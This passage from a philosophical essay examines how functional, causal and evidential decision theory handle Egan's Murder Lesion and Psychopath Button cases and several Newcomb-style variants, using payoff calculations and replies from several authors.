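Outputting "don't shoot" is worth 0, so FDT refrains. The model matches Joyce's frequencies, provided that they describe people who have decided to shoot.

In Levinstein and Soares's model, FDT is equally likely to control the act whether or not the agent has the lesion. In the nerve model, a decision to shoot is eight times as likely to take effect in someone who has the lesion and will miss. More generally, let c₁ be the chance that FDT's output makes the difference between shooting and not shooting for someone with the lesion, and c₂ the chance for someone without it. The value of outputting "shoot" is:

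−6c₁ + 8c₂

FDT shoots only if c₁ is less than 4/3 of c₂. Joyce's frequencies say how often people shoot, which does not settle either number.

The nerve model also removes the instability that made the case a problem for CDT. If the agent's options are trying to shoot and not trying, CDT values trying at −4 as well. Her decision comes before the lesion has any effect, so a growing inclination to try is no evidence about whether she has it. EDT gives the same answer for the same reason. The instability returns only if CDT treats the shot itself as the option, but on this model deciding to shoot does not guarantee that she will.

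CDT and FDT also reach the same verdict in Levinstein and Soares's model if both agents use the same graph. Levinstein and Soares give the CDT agent a graph in which the lesion influences her act directly, and the FDT agent a more detailed one in which the lesion does not affect her deliberation. A CDT agent who accepted the detailed graph would have no reason to treat her inclination to shoot as a sign that she has the lesion. She would keep her credence that she has it at 20 percent, value shooting at +2, and shoot.

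In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a game theorist suggests that FDT may be a way of clarifying ambiguous problems until standard methods give the right answer. That fits these two versions of Murder Lesion well, but not Psychopath Button. Even if an agent knows that being a psychopath consists in how she would decide, under CDT she still holds her psychopathy fixed when she compares pressing with refraining, so further detail about the case does not remove the disagreement with FDT.

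### A lesion that changes the decision function

In Yudkowsky and Soares's Smoking Lesion, the lesion determines which of two decision functions the agent runs, and she can't tell which is hers. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* also repairs the case with agents who don't know their own utility functions.

Suppose people with Mary's lesion run one decision function and people without it run another. The first function is in control 20 percent of the time, so its outputting "shoot" adds 0.2 × −30 = −6 to the average payoff. The second is in control 80 percent of the time, so its outputting "shoot" adds 0.8 × 10 = +8. FDT evaluates each function's output only by what that output would change, so people with the lesion refrain and everyone else shoots. The average payoff is +8, the same as if each person knew whether she had the lesion. A CDT agent who kept her chance of having the lesion at 20 percent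 would shoot whichever function she was running.

This model fits Murder Lesion badly. In it, only people without the lesion shoot, which reverses the correlation that Egan and Joyce describe. Joyce also stipulates that the agent cares only about whether shooting Alfred would help her fellow citizens. If people with and without the lesion have the same motives, beliefs and graph, they must all run the same decision function.

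However, the model exposes a gap in FDT. Suppose the two functions are near-copies that differ only in a detail that hardly affects the payoffs. If their outputs had to match, both would output "shoot", for a value of −6 + 8 = +2. If one function's output of "shoot" only raised the chance of the same output from the other by m, shooting would be worth −6 + 8m to the function that people with the lesion run. That function would shoot only if m were above 75 percent. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs an account of similarity between related algorithms, and that nobody has a full one yet.

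### Choosing between dependence graphs

FDT also lacks a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output. A decision function with given inputs has only one output, so an FDT agent who compares two outputs has to consider at least one that is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a correct graph. They say that how to learn such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps FDT's largest open problem.

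Levinstein and Soares think the lack of a finished theory of logical counterfactuals is not a problem in their paper, because the right dependencies are clear in every case they discuss. This is hard to reconcile with their remarks that Murder Lesion is underspecified and that there are several ways to model the button. Some of the missing information is empirical, such as whether the lesion acts before or after a decision. Neurological evidence might settle that, but a theory of logical counterfactuals would not. The theory is needed to determine whether two near-copies must match, or how much else changes when an agent supposes that she would press the button.

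Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, partly because there are no good models for supposing something impossible (*On Functional Decision Theory*, 2018). In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if Fiona, the FDT agent, supposes that her function outputs "press" when it cannot, it follows both that she is a psychopath and that she isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This shows that people can reason sensibly about some impossibilities, but it doesn't provide a rule for drawing the arrows in FDT's graph.

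Schwarz also asks whether supposing that FDT gives a different output in one problem changes its outputs in other problems. The answer matters in Psychopath Button. If supposing that Fiona presses means supposing that she would kill in many other situations, she is very probably a psychopath, but if everything else about her stays the same, she has one ruthless disposition and many decent ones. Levinstein and Soares say that if you would not press, you would also not be the kind of person who does similar things in similar circumstances.

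Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with the ordinary supposition that the agent is the kind of person who chooses a given act in this situation. This suits the dispositional reading of the button, where the kind of person she is determines whether she dies. It works less well for the lesion, because if Mary treats being the kind of person who shoots as evidence about herself, she should think she probably has the lesion, and her reasoning becomes close to EDT.

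Yudkowsky and Soares offer a rough test for telling predictors from lesions. A CDT agent would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, but she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that would not affect the lesion. On this test, Mary's lesion belongs with the smoker's. So does Paul's psychopathy if he was born with it, since no promise he makes now can change it. But Levinstein and Soares accept that a prediction made before an agent was born can depend on her decision, and the test would rule that out too. So the test doesn't show that Paul's psychopathy is independent of his decision.

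*Counterfactuals* (2019) suggests that the choice of graph depends partly on convention. People readily imagine someone smoking without the lesion having caused it, because the lesion still causes cancer and the problem still seems the same. If they imagine a predictor that no longer tracks the decision, it seems like a different problem. By this standard, Murder Lesion stays the same problem if the lesion doesn't influence Mary's deliberation, because the lesion still spoils her aim. Psychopath Button is easier to turn into a different problem, because if Paul could press the button after careful thought without being a psychopath, it would no longer seem true that only a psychopath would press it. This may be one reason why intuitions about the button are firmer.

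In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is a principled line between a lesion and a predictor. He imagines a physical condition that influences both whether people take one box and whether the opaque box contains money. FDT would treat the condition like a lesion and recommend taking both boxes. If someone instead inspects the condition, infers what the agent will do, and fills the box accordingly, FDT would presumably recommend taking one box, although the same condition still determines what is in the box. MacAskill finds it implausible that the choice should depend on whether there is an intermediary, especially as the intermediary could be more or less sophisticated.

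The same question arises for the button if it finds its victims by scanning brains. A scan that predicts each person's decision is much like Newcomb's predictor, while a scan for an abnormality that tends to make people ruthless is more like a test for a lesion. Many possible scans fall between these two.

The researcher Abram Demski, in comments on MacAskill's critique, replies that every expected-utility theory has such thresholds. A tiny change in an option's value can reverse a recommendation, and CDT's advice can change abruptly as an agent's confidence in a causal structure shifts. This is a good reply if an FDT agent can divide her confidence between graphs. Levinstein and Soares give a general formula for this in a footnote, but they don't use it because, they say, each of their cases determines a single graph.

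Applied to the button, the formula favours refraining. With the earlier figures, pressing is worth −94.5 on the dispositional reading and +4.5 on the fixed-trait reading. If d is the agent's confidence in the dispositional reading, then:

Value of pressing = −94.5d + 4.5(1 − d) = 4.5 − 99d

She should refrain if d is above 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent. In Murder Lesion, outputting "shoot" is worth −4 on the nerve model and +0.2 on Levinstein and Soares's model when the wiring overrides FDT 90 percent of the time. An agent unsure which model is right should refrain if she gives the nerve model a probability above 1 in 21. With these payoffs, an FDT agent who is seriously unsure about the structure does what Egan recommends in both cases.

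MacAskill has a deeper objection, which averaging does not answer. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means to the foreign calculator's users. He concludes that there is no objective fact about which physical processes share an algorithm, and so none about what FDT recommends. Demski agrees that this is a big challenge. He suggests that logical counterfactuals may be partly subjective, as probabilities are for many Bayesians, and notes that CDT also takes its graph as given. The comparison with CDT is only partly reassuring, because Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

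*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) grants that FDT is under-defined and proposes a "pragmatic" version designed to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections. It also argues that decision theory shades into game theory when predictors make counterfactual predictions. Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion contain no predictor, so a version of FDT that defined dependence only for predictors would leave open how to treat psychopathy or the lesion.

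### Comparing average payoffs

Levinstein and Soares criticise CDT agents for their predictable losses in Murder Lesion, but concede that people who shoot, as FDT recommends, may also do worse on average than people who don't. They attribute this to "factors outside of FDT's control". This defence is fair within their model, because people whose wiring makes them shoot lose heavily whatever FDT recommends, while people whose choices FDT determines gain 2 units on average by shooting.

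A CDT agent can defend herself in the same way. If people who shoot after deliberating are as likely as other shooters to have the lesion, then with Joyce's frequencies a CDT agent who shoots 32 percent of the time loses about 5.4 units on average, and an FDT agent who always shoots loses about 16.7. If only 20 percent of these deliberate shooters have the lesion, the CDT agent gains about 0.6 and the FDT agent gains 2. No assumption about deliberate shooters makes the CDT agent lose and the FDT agent gain when it is applied to both, so this objection to CDT fails.

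In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) is sceptical of such comparisons in general, because for almost any two theories someone can devise a case in which one does better on average. MacAskill adds that Yudkowsky and Soares use several different standards, including an agent's average payoff over time and her payoff if she faces one dilemma repeatedly. Demski proposes a more precise standard, judging a policy by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem. He also requires a "construction", a well-specified way of putting agents into the situation. Murder Lesion has no construction until someone specifies how the lesion and the decision combine. Shooting is best under the construction in Levinstein and Soares's model, but refraining is best under the one in the nerve model.

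Demski's standard also conflicts with Egan's reason for rejecting CDT, as MacAskill's example Bomb shows. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but a predictor put a bomb in it if she expected the agent to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She has left a note saying that she expected Right, and the bomb is in Left. FDT still recommends Left, because if the agent's function outputs "Left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. Demski compares an agent who objects at this point to a gambler who complains after losing a bet at excellent odds.

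In Bomb, FDT recommends an option that the agent is certain will cause the worse outcome, which is the kind of advice Egan objects to in CDT. Supporters of FDT can therefore agree with Egan that Paul should not press the button, but they cannot give Egan's reason for it.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) argues that academic decision theorists and FDT's supporters, many of whom write on the online forum LessWrong, have long disagreed because they ask different questions. In Bomb, it matters a great deal whether the question is what to commit to beforehand or what to do after seeing the bomb. The timing matters much less in Levinstein and Soares's model of Murder Lesion, where someone choosing a commitment in advance and someone deliberating with the gun in her hand both put the chance of the lesion among the people they control at 20 percent, and both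 choose to shoot.

### Whether Newcomb's problem settles Egan's cases

Ahmed and the philosopher Harold Noonan both argue that if taking two boxes is rational in Newcomb's problem, so is pressing Egan's button, but they draw opposite conclusions. Ahmed's *Push the Button* (2012) argues that if pressing is irrational, preferences in a related case must violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Ahmed finds this untenable, so he concludes that Egan's case does not refute CDT. Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, is sure that pressing is irrational and concludes that taking two boxes is too.

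Noonan's main example is Newcomb's Firebomb, which comes from Egan. An opaque box definitely contains $1,000,000, along with a firebomb. The agent can take it alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. If a nearly infallible predictor expected her to take both, opening the transparent box sets off the bomb and burns the million. To connect this with Newcomb's problem, Noonan adds a second transparent box containing $900, which she can take instead of the $1,000. The predictor rigged both transparent boxes if he expected her to take the $1,000, and neither otherwise.

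The reasoning then follows Ahmed's comparison of buttons A and B. Someone who takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem should prefer the $1,000 box to the $900 box, since the predictor has already acted. She should also prefer the opaque box plus $900 to the opaque box alone, because choosing the $900 is almost no evidence that the predictor has rigged anything. She should therefore take both boxes in the Firebomb, even though she expects this to burn a million dollars.

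FDT rejects the preference for the $1,000 box, because the predictor's action depends on the output of the agent's decision function. If the predictor is always right and nothing else sets off the bomb, the outcomes are:

| Output of the decision function | Does the predictor rig the boxes? | Payoff |
|---|---|---:|
| Opaque box and $900 | No | $1,000,900 |
| Opaque box alone | No | $1,000,000 |
| Opaque box and $1,000 | Yes | $1,000 |

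Without the $900 box, FDT recommends taking only the opaque box, as Noonan does. But agreeing with Noonan about Newcomb's problem and the Firebomb does not commit FDT to refraining in Psychopath Button or Murder Lesion. Noonan's argument shows at most that two-boxers should press, not that one-boxers should refrain. On the fixed-trait reading, FDT can recommend both taking one box and pressing, because the prediction depends on FDT's output and the psychopathy doesn't.

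Noonan has a separate reason for thinking that pressing is irrational. Someone who takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem knows that she will get more than she would have got by taking one, whatever the opaque box contains, but pressing the button doesn't guarantee a better result than not pressing. Because pressing correlates with psychopathy, someone who presses is also virtually certain that she won't both press and survive, so Noonan thinks she can't reasonably aim at that outcome.

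Noonan's argument assumes that the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath applies to the agent. On the dispositional reading it does, and FDT agrees that she should refrain. On the fixed-trait reading, an agent with a 5 percent chance of being a psychopath has a 95 percent chance of surviving if she presses because of her own deliberation. Noonan extends his argument to Murder Lesion without working through the case. In Levinstein and Soares's model of that case, an agent whose decision controls her act has an 80 percent chance of hitting Alfred, so she can reasonably try to hit him.

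In the 2010 preprint of *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed argues that Egan's examples add nothing to any existing case against CDT. A supporter of FDT can largely agree. On the dispositional reading of the button case, CDT holds fixed something that depends on the agent's decision function, which is the same mistake FDT's supporters see in its treatment of Newcomb's problem. On the fixed-trait reading, FDT also recommends pressing if the chance of being a psychopath is low enough, so its supporters can't object to CDT for doing the same.
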